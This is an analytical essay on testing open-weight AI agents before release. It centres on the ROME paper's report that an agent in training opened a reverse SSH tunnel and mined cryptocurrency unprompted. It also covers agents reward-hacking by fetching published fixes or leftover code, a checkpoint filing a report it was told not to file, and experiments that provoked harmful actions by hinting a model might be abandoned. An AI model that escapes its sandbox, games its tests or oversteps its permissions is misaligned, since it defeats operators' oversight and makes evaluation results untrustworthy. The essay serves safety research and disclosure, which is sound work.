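# Testing open-weight AI agents before release when safety incidents are reported only in pre-prints

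## What open-weight agents, pre-prints and safety incidents are

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as running code or editing files, over many steps. Some developers publish their agents' weights, the trained numerical parameters that determine what the model does, so that anyone can download and run them. They usually also publish a technical paper, which occasionally includes a few paragraphs about something the agent did during training that nobody had asked for. Those paragraphs may be the only first-hand record of the event. The main example is ROME, an agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on ROME, reports that the agent mined cryptocurrency without being asked and opened a covert outbound connection.

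Events like these are safety incidents, in which an agent did, or tried to do, something its operator had not allowed. The term covers attempts that a firewall stopped as well as those that did damage, whatever the motive. Anyone can get the model's weights, but the developer normally keeps the training logs and the exact version that misbehaved, which makes it difficult for others to decide whether to use the model or whether it should have been released.

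### Training by attempt and score

Developers usually train an agent in stages. ROME's developers first trained an existing language model on more code and general text, then had it imitate good examples, and finally used reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, and a training program adjusts it to favour the kinds of attempts that score well. RL matters so much for safety incidents because the model's own commands run on real machines during this stage.

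Verma (2026) gives an example in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs. Verma set a 14-billion-parameter model to repair real bugs in public code repositories, using about 280 tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark. The model issued a command, received the output, and repeated this until it submitted a fix. The repository's tests then determined the reward, which was 1 if they all passed and 0 otherwise. A trajectory is the record of one such attempt, containing the model's actions and what the environment returned. ROME's developers trained it on more than a million trajectories.

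As *TVCACHE* (2026), a paper on speeding up this kind of training, describes, the agent makes several attempts at the same task in parallel, and once all have ended, the program pools the rewards and then uses them to change the parameters. Verma's method compares each attempt's score with the others in its group and makes actions from the better attempts more likely. If every attempt scores zero, none is better than the others, so the program has no basis for changing the parameters. This happened often, since only about 5% of Verma's attempts passed any test.

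When the reward is only 1 or 0, an attempt that breaks a rule while passing the tests gets the same score as one that follows the rules, unless the developer has built a separate check for violations. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high score by exploiting the test or the environment instead of doing the task.

### The sandbox, and incidents before release

A half-trained model will run commands that nobody has checked, so developers put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain what the agent does. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, each sandbox is a small virtual machine that the system destroys when the attempt at a task ends. ROME's developers also ran each task in its own sandbox, each with its own network access rules, and built the system to handle tens of thousands of environments at once. At that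 scale, nobody watches the attempts as they happen. After a sandbox is destroyed, only the data that the developer's systems recorded remains.

The network is the hardest part to get right because an agent with unrestricted internet access can look up the published fix for the bug it is supposed to repair. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes an audit of 731 trajectories in which 57% of the reward hacks came from looking up the fix this way and another 9% from finding it in the project history supplied with the task. On SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, 63% of one leading model's successes came from retrieving the answer. Closing both routes cut that model's score from 87.1% to 73.0%.

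Developers usually route a program's traffic with proxy variables, but an agent can see and unset these, so *Arctic-SWE* blocks traffic in the network itself. Each sandbox also starts by trying to reach three addresses that should be unreachable, and the run fails immediately if any of them responds. Verma went further and cut off the network entirely. The agent still attempted risky commands, according to the logs, including one that makes files impossible to change, which can jam the environment or interfere with the tests. Verma concluded that cutting off the network is necessary but insufficient, and that commands must be filtered too.

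So an agent can misbehave on the developer's own machines, long before any user meets it. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke such behaviour by training models with reinforcement learning on ordinary programming problems and adding a background story to the instructions. One story, for instance, said that the model's results were saved to a file and that poor results might lead the developers to abandon the model. In the 36 scenarios that gave only background, with no hint of a harmful method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced at least one harmful action in 74.4% of training runs, and Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched on did so in 5.8%. These figures don't estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong, because the researchers wrote the stories to tempt the models and counted any run with a single harmful output. But they show that harmful actions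 can appear in training when neither the task nor the reward calls for them.

The version of a model that misbehaved in training may not be the version that was released. The weights change throughout RL, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. ROME's training system periodically sent updated weights to the machines generating new attempts, and it discarded attempts from versions that were too old. Neighbouring versions can differ a great deal. In Verma's first run on the bug-repair tasks, the model should have been writing multi-line edits, but after thirty training steps it was producing outputs of only about four tokens (word fragments). That collapse was an extreme case, but smaller changes in behaviour are the purpose of training. The released model may never have done what an earlier checkpoint did, and it may also have picked up habits that the earlier one lacked.

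### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not its training data and code are public. Developers and journalists often call such models open-source, and *Let It Flow* uses that word for ROME. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) defines the term more strictly. Version 1.0 of its *Open Source AI Definition* requires a developer to provide the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition gives checkpoints from key intermediate stages of training as an example of what the parameters might include.

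The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, classes most publicly released models as open-weight only. Its example is Meta's Llama family, which has restrictive licence terms and comes with code for running the models but not for training them.

The difference determines what an outsider can do about a reported incident. With the weights alone, a laboratory can run the finished model, give it tools and watch it. It cannot rerun the training in which the incident happened, because that also requires the data, the code and the training environment. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which is otherwise favourable to openness, acknowledges that weights alone do not allow anyone to reproduce the training from end to end. Even a release that fully met OSI's definition could leave out the developer's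 security logs, which the definition does not mention.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A hosted model is one that users reach only through servers the developer controls, so the developer can change it for everyone at once if it behaves badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month, because it had released that model's weights.

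Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real obstacle for casual misusers, but it doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. The developer also can't rely on safeguards around the model, because anyone running a copy can switch off the filters and can often train away the model's refusals with a small number of examples.

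The developer of a hosted model can fix a problem whether a test finds it before launch or a month later. If a test finds a problem in an open-weight model a month after release, the developer can warn users but can no longer change who has the model. A test can stop the release only before the weights are uploaded, so Tse and colleagues want lower thresholds for concern for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They describe one staged release, of the model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first examined it in controlled settings, then the developer offered wider access through its servers, and it released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Z.AI, which makes GLM, co-wrote the framework, so this too is a developer's account of its own conduct.

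The stakes grow as open models improve. The UK government's AI institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Much of the work on testing before release concerns misuse, meaning what a malicious person could do with the weights. An agent that opens a network connection nobody requested is a different problem. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks they examine because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. That comparison may be right, but a developer who has seen such an incident still has little guidance on what to test for.

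### How an incident becomes known

Word of an incident in training can reach outsiders through four channels, and the checking differs in each.

A pre-print is a paper made public without peer review, usually on a server such as arXiv, where moderators only screen submissions. Its authors are the only people certain to have checked its contents. The same servers also carry reviewed work, such as the paper by Casper and colleagues, which was reviewed on OpenReview, a public reviewing site. A model card is the developer's short description of a released model, published with the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) calls model cards the main way to disclose a model's capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations, but the developer writes the card and nobody else has to approve it. A company statement, such as a blog post or an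 answer to a journalist, is checked by the company's own staff, and reporters who question it seldom see the underlying records. A report to an authority goes to officials, who can check it using whatever evidence the law lets them demand.

The law so far focuses on disclosure. Zhang cites California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to share how they govern and reduce risk, and the documentation duties in the European Union's AI Act. For the severe misuse risks Zhang studies, governments have mostly enforced transparency and left the technical measures to developers.

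### Two questions and three views

Checking the report on a model like ROME means establishing whether the agent did what the report describes, and whether it did so for the reasons given. That takes logs, the sandbox configuration and ideally the checkpoint involved, most of which only the developer holds. Even if the report can't be checked, an outsider might still be able to test the model, but would need the weights, a sandbox and a set of tasks.

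An accurate incident report does not show that the released model is dangerous. The report might be correct in every detail while the released model is harmless, because later training removed the behaviour. Confirming the report therefore does not show what the released weights will do, and the report can still be true if a test of those weights finds no problem. The report might also be mistaken, because a misconfigured server or an intruder caused the incident, and the released model could still be dangerous in ways the authors never noticed.

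People disagree about what to do with such a report. Some think developers should publish what they saw, release the weights and let others test the model. Others think nobody should treat the report as an established fact about the model until someone other than its authors corroborates it with evidence. A third group thinks developers should have to report such incidents to an authority and let outside inspectors examine the evidence.

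## The ROME report and the release of its weights

In ROME's case, all three views have to be based on the same two paragraphs, about 350 words in total, which open section 3.1.4 of *Let It Flow*. That section describes how the team assembled its safety training data. Neither the abstract nor the conclusion mentions the incident. Everything published about it since appears to come from this passage, so its exact wording matters.

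### From firewall alert to agent

Early one morning, while the team was generating trajectories on its training servers, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security-policy violations from those servers. The alerts were severe and varied. Some were for attempts to probe or reach other machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations for a currency's network. The team's training charts had shown no sign of a problem, so the first evidence came from a security service that was separate from the training program but belongs to the same corporate group.

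The team at first treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident, such as a mistake in the rules for outgoing traffic or an intrusion. But the violations recurred intermittently across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. That makes a one-off glitch unlikely, although a lasting configuration error or a persistent intruder could also cause repeated alerts.

Next the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own system records and RL traces. The suspicious traffic "consistently coincided" with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. This match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an agent in training spends most of its time doing both, in many sandboxes at once, so some overlap would be likely whatever the cause. The model logs for those episodes are stronger evidence. In them, the team saw the agent itself start the tool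 calls and code that led to the network activity, though the report quotes none of these logs.

The authors describe two behaviours. In what they call the most striking instance, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an external address. SSH is a standard way to control one computer from another over an encrypted link. A firewall normally blocks connections from outside, but in a reverse tunnel the inside machine starts the connection, and the outside machine can then send traffic back over it. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on the graphics processors (GPUs) set aside for the team's work, which took computing power away from training and raised its cost.

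The ROME report is more specific about the tunnel than about the mining. It says that the agent "established and used" the tunnel, but says of the mining only that the authors observed an unauthorised use of GPU capacity. It does not explain how they concluded that traffic resembling mining was mining. The sentence after the one about GPU capacity attributes both events to the agent's use of tools, but the report does not say whether they happened in the same episode.

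The authors state firmly that no task prompt asked for tunnelling or mining and that no task required either. They call the events "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under RL. The phrase is awkward because, in writing on AI safety, an instrumental action is a means to some further goal, while a side effect serves no goal. The authors never identify a goal that mining might have served.

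### What the authors left out

For a passage that describes a security breach on production servers, the account is thin. The authors do not give:

- the date of the first alert, or how long the team took to trace it to the agent;
- the number of episodes involved;
- any logs or firewall records, even in excerpt;
- the checkpoint that was running at the time;
- the task the agent was supposed to be doing;
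- the amount mined, the currency, or the computing time lost;
- the destination of the outgoing connection, or what passed through it.

A company can have good reasons to withhold raw logs or a network address, but it is harder to see why a date or a count would be sensitive, especially since the ROME report describes consolidating the logs "across the entire dataset" and analysing them statistically. The report gives no figures from that analysis. Without a count, readers can't tell whether the behaviour occurred in one attempt in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. The number of ROME's training trajectories, about a million, can't be used as the total number of attempts either, because other models produced many of them.

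The report does not identify the checkpoint that misbehaved, which matters most to anyone considering using the released model. The incident passage calls the model only "the agent", never ROME. The authors built their safety data in response to the incident and prepared it for later rounds of imitation and RL. The version that misbehaved was therefore almost certainly earlier than the released one, but how much earlier, and how different, is unknown.

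The paper also gives little detail about the containment. Elsewhere, the authors praise the "strong sandbox isolation and fine-grained permission control" of ROCK, the system that ran ROME's sandboxes. They also say that iFlow CLI, the program that connects the model to its tools, can intercept destructive commands before they run. But they do not report what network rules the sandbox had during the incident, whether the interception was switched on, or how an agent confined to a sandbox came to use GPUs. The published account therefore fits two very different incidents. The agent may have got past tight controls, or the controls may have been loose and the agent may simply have used the access it had.

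### The response, and the missing safety scores

The ROME report sorts the problems found in the logs, which it calls general-security issues, into three categories. Safety and security covers harmful actions, whether the agent takes them spontaneously or under the influence of malicious inputs. Controllability covers staying within the limits that people set, such as not crossing boundaries through tool calls and not doing anything irreversible without permission. Trustworthiness covers honest and traceable behaviour, including having no hidden side objectives and not tampering with logs. The report does not state which category most of the incidents fell into, or whether the agent ever tried to conceal anything, though its tool calls did appear in the logs.

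The team then collected, bought and synthesised a varied set of risky scenarios, and built a red-teaming system, designed to provoke failures, that inserts them into otherwise harmless tasks. In their example, the agent has an ordinary code-editing job, and something in the task nudges it towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. The nudge could come from the instructions, from malicious files or vulnerable components in the code, or from a tool with misleading documentation or harmful side effects. Finally, the team produced what they call golden trajectories, examples of the agent completing such tasks safely, for further training.

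This programme is sensible, but it fits the incident imperfectly. Most of the scenarios as described contain a lure or a trap, which the agent learns to avoid. The ROME report says the tunnel and the mining came about without any lure. Training on traps may well make an agent more careful in general, as the team intended. They could have measured whether it did so here by running the same scenarios on the model before and after the new training.

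The ROME report includes no measurement of whether the agent stays within its permissions. Its evaluation section gives 16 scores for ROME, covering terminal work, tool use and general agent tasks such as web research and shopping, and all of them measure how often the agent completes the task. The team's new benchmark, Terminal Bench Pro, includes security as one of its eight subject areas, but the security tasks are jobs that users need done, and unit tests check whether the agent has done them, so a high score would not show that the agent stays within its permissions.

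The appendix compares ROME with four other models on 100 tasks drawn from real users' logs, with human experts judging functionality, layout, code quality, structure and innovation. (The number of experts is 20 in the text but 30 in a caption, an error that a reviewer might have caught.) None of the five criteria concerns unauthorised actions either. The paper therefore has no safety score for ROME from before or after the fix, although it describes the new data as built partly to allow "systematic evaluation".

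The fix described also consists entirely of training data. The passage does not mention any changes to the sandbox, firewall rules or monitoring, or any report to an authority, whether legally required or voluntary. It ends with a promise of more systematic work in future.

### The release

The team posted the paper on arXiv on 31 December 2025 and revised it in January 2026. None of the main press reports compared the two versions, so it is unclear whether the first included the incident passage. This matters for judging the developers' conduct. If the first version included the passage, they disclosed the incident before releasing the weights. If they added it in January, whether they disclosed the incident before the release depends on the day they added it.

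An account called FutureLivingLab later published the weights on Hugging Face as *iFlow-ROME*. On 30 January, the model's file listing showed that they had been uploaded 18 days earlier, on about 12 January. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially.

FutureLivingLab posted *ROME-30B-A3B (Coming Soon)*, a placeholder model card, before the weights were available, while the project was still "under final review". Its section headed "Production-Grade Safety" appears with the same wording in *ROME-30B-A3B*, the card published with the weights. In that section, the developers describe ROME as designed for autonomous work in real environments and as "rigorously aligned and red-teamed" against unauthorised access and unsafe use of tools. They add that they built it with "deployment-grade safety guarantees in mind".

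The claims about red-teaming match the work described in section 3.1.4. The rest is hard to reconcile with the paper. In the incident passage, the authors write that current models are "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability" and that this limits their reliable use in real-world settings. A user who reads only the card would get nearly the opposite impression. The card doesn't mention the incident. It links to the paper for "full experimental details", but its performance table covers only two capability benchmarks, and the paper has no safety results to support the heading. The paper is also inconsistent on this point, since the authors write in the introduction that ROME has been "stably deployed in production".

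The developer could easily have added one sentence to the model card, stating that an earlier version had opened unauthorised connections in training and that the team had since retrained it. Users would then have known which behaviour to watch for and which network access to block.

Few people seem to have adopted the model. At one point FutureLivingLab's page showed 62 downloads over the previous month, and no commercial service on Hugging Face was hosting the model. But the page also linked to seven quantised versions, which store the model's parameters at lower precision so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Most individual users would need one of these, because ROME's unquantised parameters take up roughly 60 gigabytes. Each version is a separate model with its own page and download count, and a correction to ROME would reach it only if somebody quantised the corrected model.

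### How the public found out

For two months hardly anyone outside the field noticed the passage. In the first week of March 2026 Alexander Long, who founded and runs the decentralised AI research firm Pluralis, posted it on X and called it an "insane sequence of statements buried in an Alibaba tech report". Press coverage began on 7 March with Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) followed a day later and recounts Long's role. By then the weights had been publicly available for nearly eight weeks.

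Both outlets asked Alibaba and the research team for comment and got no immediate reply. The Block also tried the lead author, Weixun Wang. Neither the company nor the researchers appear to have commented publicly on the incident since. Journalists therefore had only the passage to work from, and several added details it did not contain.

### How the story changed

The most consequential addition was a motive. The Block interpreted "instrumental side effects" to mean that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. The ROME report does not say this. ZDNet Korea's *알리바바 AI에이전트, 스스로 가상자산 채굴 시도*, which was based on The Block's report, presented the explanation as a possibility. IBTimes Singapore's *Alibaba Built an AI to Write Code* said the agent "apparently reasoned" its way to the same conclusion, and in the next sentence called mining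 "a rational move" from ROME's perspective. ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) attributed a similar account to the research team, which turned a journalist's reading of one ambiguous phrase into a finding.

Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the incident to the idea of convergent instrumental goals, according to which powerful AI systems would seek things like resources and survival whatever their final aims, because these help with almost any aim. The incident may be an example, but only if the agent mined cryptocurrency in order to achieve something else, and the ROME report offers no evidence that it did.

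The reward doesn't explain the mining. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* presented mining as a route to a high score. But in *Let It Flow*, the agent earns a positive reward only when an attempt passes all of its unit tests, and the paper gives no reason to think that mining could help with that. Live Science also reported that ROME had made no conscious decision to go rogue and that the trigger for the mining was unclear. The published evidence supports only the second of these points.

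News reports also described a broader remedy than the paper, which mentions only new training data. Axios and Live Science reported that the researchers put tighter restrictions on the model as well as changing its training. ETV Bharat reported that the team hardened its sandboxes, and IBTimes Singapore listed stricter sandbox controls among the company's responses. Of all the differences between the coverage and the paper, this one could do the most practical harm, because readers would conclude that the team had closed the hole in the environment. A laboratory that believed this and copied ROME's setup might leave the same route open.

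Other accounts also changed smaller details. Semafor reported that ROME "was stopped" after the alarms, but the paper describes recurring violations and never mentions halting a run. Live Science wrote that the behaviour did not appear in the training stage. The traffic came from the training servers, so Live Science seems to have misread the paper's remark that the first signal came from the firewall and not from training curves. The Block and ETV Bharat treated the tunnel and the mining as separate incidents, though it is unclear whether they were. The account that departs furthest from the paper is grith's *Alibaba's AI Agent Hijacked GPUs and Dug Reverse SSH Tunnels*, a blog post by a company preparing to sell a security product for AI agents. It says the agent also got into cloud billing accounts to authorise premium computing. Nothing in the paper supports this, and the post says the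 company's product would block that action.

Some coverage stayed closer to the report's wording. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* quoted the key sentences at length, so readers could see what the authors claimed and how little detail they gave.

The incident is also listed in at least one official database, the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The monitor collects incidents from the news and uses AI to write the descriptions. The OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* fairly summarises the press reports, but its machine-written explanation of why the event qualifies as an incident never mentions ROME. It discusses a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, agents that deleted emails against orders, outages at Amazon's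 cloud service and AI toys that shared explicit material with children. The software had probably drawn on a news article that covered several stories. The OECD warns on the page that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views. Even so, a researcher counting entries in the database would count ROME as an incident that caused actual harm, although the harms cited in the explanation were caused by other systems.

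## The case for publishing first and letting others test

Those who think developers should publish what they saw, release the weights and let others test mainly worry that requiring proof first may lead some developers to leave incidents out rather than report them better. The ROME team could have dropped its two paragraphs about the incident, and few readers would have noticed. If a journal or regulator had insisted on full logs and an outside inspection before publication, deleting the passage would have been the easiest way to comply.

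Even a thin report is useful on the day it appears, because laboratories don't have to pay for it, ask permission to read it, or wait for a journal to publish it. A laboratory that reads about ROME can block outgoing SSH connections from its training machines the same afternoon and set an alarm for GPU activity unrelated to any training job. If the report turns out to be wrong, the laboratory will have lost very little by taking these precautions.

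Publishing the weights, unlike publishing only a paper, lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model in their own sandbox, with tasks and tools the developer never tried. A company that hosts its model can refuse a critic access or change the model between tests, but someone who has downloaded the weights has a fixed copy and can give a second tester the same one.

Developers of open models mostly express this view by publishing first, though some also give reasons. Xiaomi released training tasks and software with *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of large models, in the hope of giving other researchers a "fair, strong, and reproducible baseline". In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, a Microsoft-led paper on software for training agents, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that other training systems rarely come with the data and complete scripts needed to repeat a result, and they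 released theirs. Both teams are arguing about research in general. Applying the argument to safety incidents takes a further step, because outsiders then have to trust the developer's account of an event as well as its software.

### Three reports that came with a remedy

Both of these teams, and a third at Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, caught their coding agents copying answers during training. All three published what they found and what they did about it.

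He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on bugs that the makers of a public dataset had planted in real Python projects. The agent was supposed to work out each repair. Instead it sometimes found the correct code in one of four ways:

- searching the project's history in Git, the tool that records every change to a code base;
- downloading the original source from GitHub with a command-line tool;
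- using Python's package installer to fetch a published copy;
- writing a short Python program to download it.

The team responded by disabling Git commands, hiding the folder that holds the history, and blocking all outgoing connections except those to a short list of approved services. They had found several of the cases by recording the training attempts and having other AI agents search the records. But they don't say whether the agent cheated in a handful of attempts or in thousands, or how often it tried to cheat after the changes.

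Anyone building a similar sandbox can still use the four disclosed routes as a checklist and copy the simple network rule. The team also released the whole workflow, which needs only about 6,000 training tasks and what they call modest computing power. An outsider who doubts the account could rerun the training with the safeguards off and count the incidents.

*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the paper from Huawei and the Academy, does report how often an agent found existing code instead of writing its own. The researchers trained 27-billion-parameter models on several kinds of task at once. On one bug-repair task, the model used a Git command to look up the published fix. In CodeWorld, a set of tasks in which the agent had to build whole features, it recovered the target code from copies left elsewhere on the machine, such as in build folders and software caches. In one early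 run, the agent did this in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward.

Copying was therefore about three and a half times as common among rewarded attempts as among attempts overall. Since RL strengthens whatever rewarded attempts have in common, training was teaching the model to look for leftover copies. The team removed the exposed history, the build files and the spare copies, and protected the test files from tampering. They report no copying rate after the clean-up, so it is unclear how well it worked.

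The Maco-RL team also published fixes that failed. On a set of simulated office tasks, a language model helped grade the agent's work and was too lenient about malformed commands. At training step 93, it gave full marks to an attempt in which the system had rejected the agent's commands 90 times over 144 turns. Two steps later, all 256 office attempts used for training contained such rejections. The researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint and added a small penalty for each error, but the problem returned by step 146. They then restarted with shorter attempts, and training collapsed again at step 187. Training stayed stable, up to step 270, only when they ended an attempt with zero reward at the first malformed command. Journal articles often leave out failed fixes, and reading about these could save another team weeks.

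One example in the same paper comes closer to a safety incident. The task was to evaluate suppliers of computer servers, with explicit instructions not to place orders or contact the suppliers. An early checkpoint found a rule about archiving evaluations, decided that it applied, and submitted a procurement report to the finance system, which nobody had asked it to do. The test gave it a score of zero. A later checkpoint considered the same action, noted that the user had not requested it, and saved the report as a local file instead. Zhang and colleagues name both checkpoints and print extracts from the model's reasoning and commands. The finance system was part of a test, and they chose this pair because the first attempt failed and the second succeeded, so the example can't be used to estimate how often the agent oversteps. But the extracts let readers see what the agent did and why the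 researchers think it did it, and an incident report could include similar ones without exposing a company's network.

Xiaomi's team went furthest with prevention. They describe five versions of the copying problem, each with a short extract from the model's reasoning. In one, the model had to repair a bug in pytest, a testing tool. Its reasoning raised the possibility of a more recent fix, and it then installed a later release and read the corrected code. The team first trained the model on rewritten versions of such cases, in which it catches the mistake and continues properly. They then removed leaked answers from the training environments, cut the history back to the point where each task begins, and isolated the network.

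Next the team ran what they call a hack agent, whose only job was to find remaining ways to cheat. It found many that they had not seen during training. They fixed these and reran the agent until it found no working exploit in any environment. During training, an automated grader compared attempts at the same task and set the reward to zero whenever it confirmed that an attempt had relied on a leaked answer.

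With these defences in place, confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run for both trained models. This is the only figure in the three reports for how much cheating remained after a remedy. It is encouraging, but each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so a rate just under 2% would still mean several hundred hacked attempts per step. The figure also comes from Xiaomi's own grader and includes only the cheating it detected, and the team gives no comparable figure for a run without the defences.

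Outsiders can reuse much of this work. Xiaomi released about 7,000 training tasks with automatic checks, the training software, a 9-billion-parameter model to start from and a running log of the main training run. But about 1,000 of the tasks train an agent to trigger known vulnerabilities in real software, which the team calls a foundational offensive skill. Anyone can repeat this training for any purpose, and it raised the small model's score on one of Xiaomi's cybersecurity tests from 31.3 to 47.0.

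Together, the three reports support the publish-first view. Separate teams using different models all caught agents fetching published fixes, and the audit in *Arctic-SWE* found the same behavior. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the problem is real without seeing the logs. This agreement does not extend to the tunnels or mining in ROME's incident, so it does not make that incident more certain.

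The reports are weaker evidence that developers will voluntarily disclose bad news in general. Copied answers inflate scores and spoil the training, so a team has to fix the leak anyway, and disclosing it makes the team's results more believable. Disclosing a security breach on company servers has no such benefit. Nobody knows how many breaches go unreported, and the claim that stricter rules would make developers disclose less is a prediction about incentives that can't be tested with these papers.

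### What arXiv checks and what it preserves

arXiv can publish such reports quickly because it checks very little. Its moderators are volunteers with expertise in their fields who, according to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*, look at whether a submission is in the right subject area and likely to interest researchers. If it looks acceptable, they do nothing and the paper goes online. A typical day may mean screening ten papers in about ten minutes.

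The rules allow moderators to reject a paper that contains falsified material or seriously misrepresents data. But in the minute they spend on each paper, they can notice a missing bibliography but can't establish whether a firewall alert was genuine. arXiv doesn't ask for the alert or require authors to supply it. Its acceptance of the ROME paper is therefore no evidence that the agent opened a tunnel.

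The server is much better at preserving what authors wrote. *Submission Version Availability*, arXiv's guide to versions, explains that every public version of a paper remains permanently available. Authors who want to change something must post a new version, which gets its own number and date. Readers can therefore check whether the first version of the ROME paper already contained the incident.

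Withdrawing a paper from arXiv doesn't erase it. Under the rules in *Withdrawing an article*, the author must give a specific reason, which arXiv displays publicly on a new version with no link to the text. Readers can still open the earlier versions in full. A company that regrets an admission can delete a blog post or rewrite a model card, but it can't quietly remove a passage from arXiv. Authors do withdraw papers, and Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn papers in a dataset called *WithdrarXiv*. But a withdrawal usually depends on authors deciding that they were wrong or on someone else pointing out a problem, and outsiders are unlikely to do that when only the developer can investigate the incident.

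Moderation is also under strain. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to its announcement of new limits, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Screening the September 2026 submissions for one minute each would take more than 670 hours. Those submissions also produced almost 9,000 support requests. The Russian outlet The Insider reported that the artificial intelligence category grew fastest, more than sixfold in two years.

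On 1 October 2026 arXiv therefore limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Papers that moderators decline also count, because they take up time too. A paper with many authors counts only against the person who uploads it, so telescoper (2026), a physics blogger, expects large collaborations to get around the rule by taking turns uploading.

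The limit will therefore hardly affect a company with dozens of researchers, but it might affect an independent tester who works alone and wants to report on several models. Moderators have also complained about thin papers on narrow subjects, and a two-page note reporting that a test of one model found nothing could easily look like one. Publishing first depends on others being able to respond, and the pressure on arXiv may hinder those responses more than the original reports.

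A stricter rule for essays could have a similar effect. According to The Decoder, arXiv now requires peer review before it accepts computer science surveys and position papers, which argue for a point of view, but not before it accepts ordinary research papers. A developer can therefore describe an incident in a research paper without peer review, while a critic who wants to argue that the description is unconvincing may first have to find a journal or conference. A critic with enough material could instead use arXiv's category for formal comments on other papers.

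arXiv has become tougher about one kind of falsehood. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model now risk a year's suspension, CERN Courier (2026) reported, if there is "incontrovertible evidence" of it, such as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's leftover instructions. Moderators can find that evidence in the text itself. An invented or misunderstood security incident would leave nothing comparable, because the proof lies in the developer's records. The stricter rule also sits uneasily with arXiv's purpose. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes its stated mission of sharing research "quickly and freely", and one critic told the outlet that this has never meant checking quality.

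### What peer review would add

Peer review is the next step up from a pre-print, and one prominent open-weight model has been through it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems, in January 2025. Eight specialists reviewed the paper on it, which *Nature* published in September 2025 with the referees' reports and the authors' replies. R1 was not built as an agent and the paper reported no incident like ROME's, but the exchange shows what referees can obtain from a developer.

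The referees asked for more about safety because the submitted paper said little about how DeepSeek had tested the model and nothing about how easily someone could build an unsafe system on the open weights. The authors added a long safety report to the supplementary material, covering public and in-house tests, several languages, attempts to talk the model out of its restrictions, and comparisons with rival models. They acknowledge in the article itself that such attempts can extract dangerous instructions and that further training can weaken the model's protections. They rate R1's own safety as moderate, roughly level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They rate it higher when a separate system filters its inputs and outputs, but anyone who runs the downloaded weights has to supply that system.

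These additions are substantial, and the ROME paper would have benefited from the same treatment. A competent referee would probably have asked for the missing episode count, the checkpoint, and safety scores from before and after retraining, and might also have asked for a few log lines with addresses removed.

But referees work from what researchers send them. They don't normally visit a company, search its servers or question its engineers, and a journal has no power to make a developer hand over records. For example, some people suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's systems. In their replies to the referees, DeepSeek's researchers denied this, but accepted that the web pages used in training would have included some AI-written text. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said afterwards that he could not be completely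 sure, but found the denial plausible, mainly because other laboratories had used DeepSeek's published method and got good results without such examples.

The best available check on DeepSeek's answer came from outsiders who had read the paper and tried the method themselves, which favours publishing first. They could do so because the claim was about a method that works on other people's computers. A claim that a particular agent opened a particular connection one morning is harder to check this way, and even a successful replication would show only that such a thing can happen.

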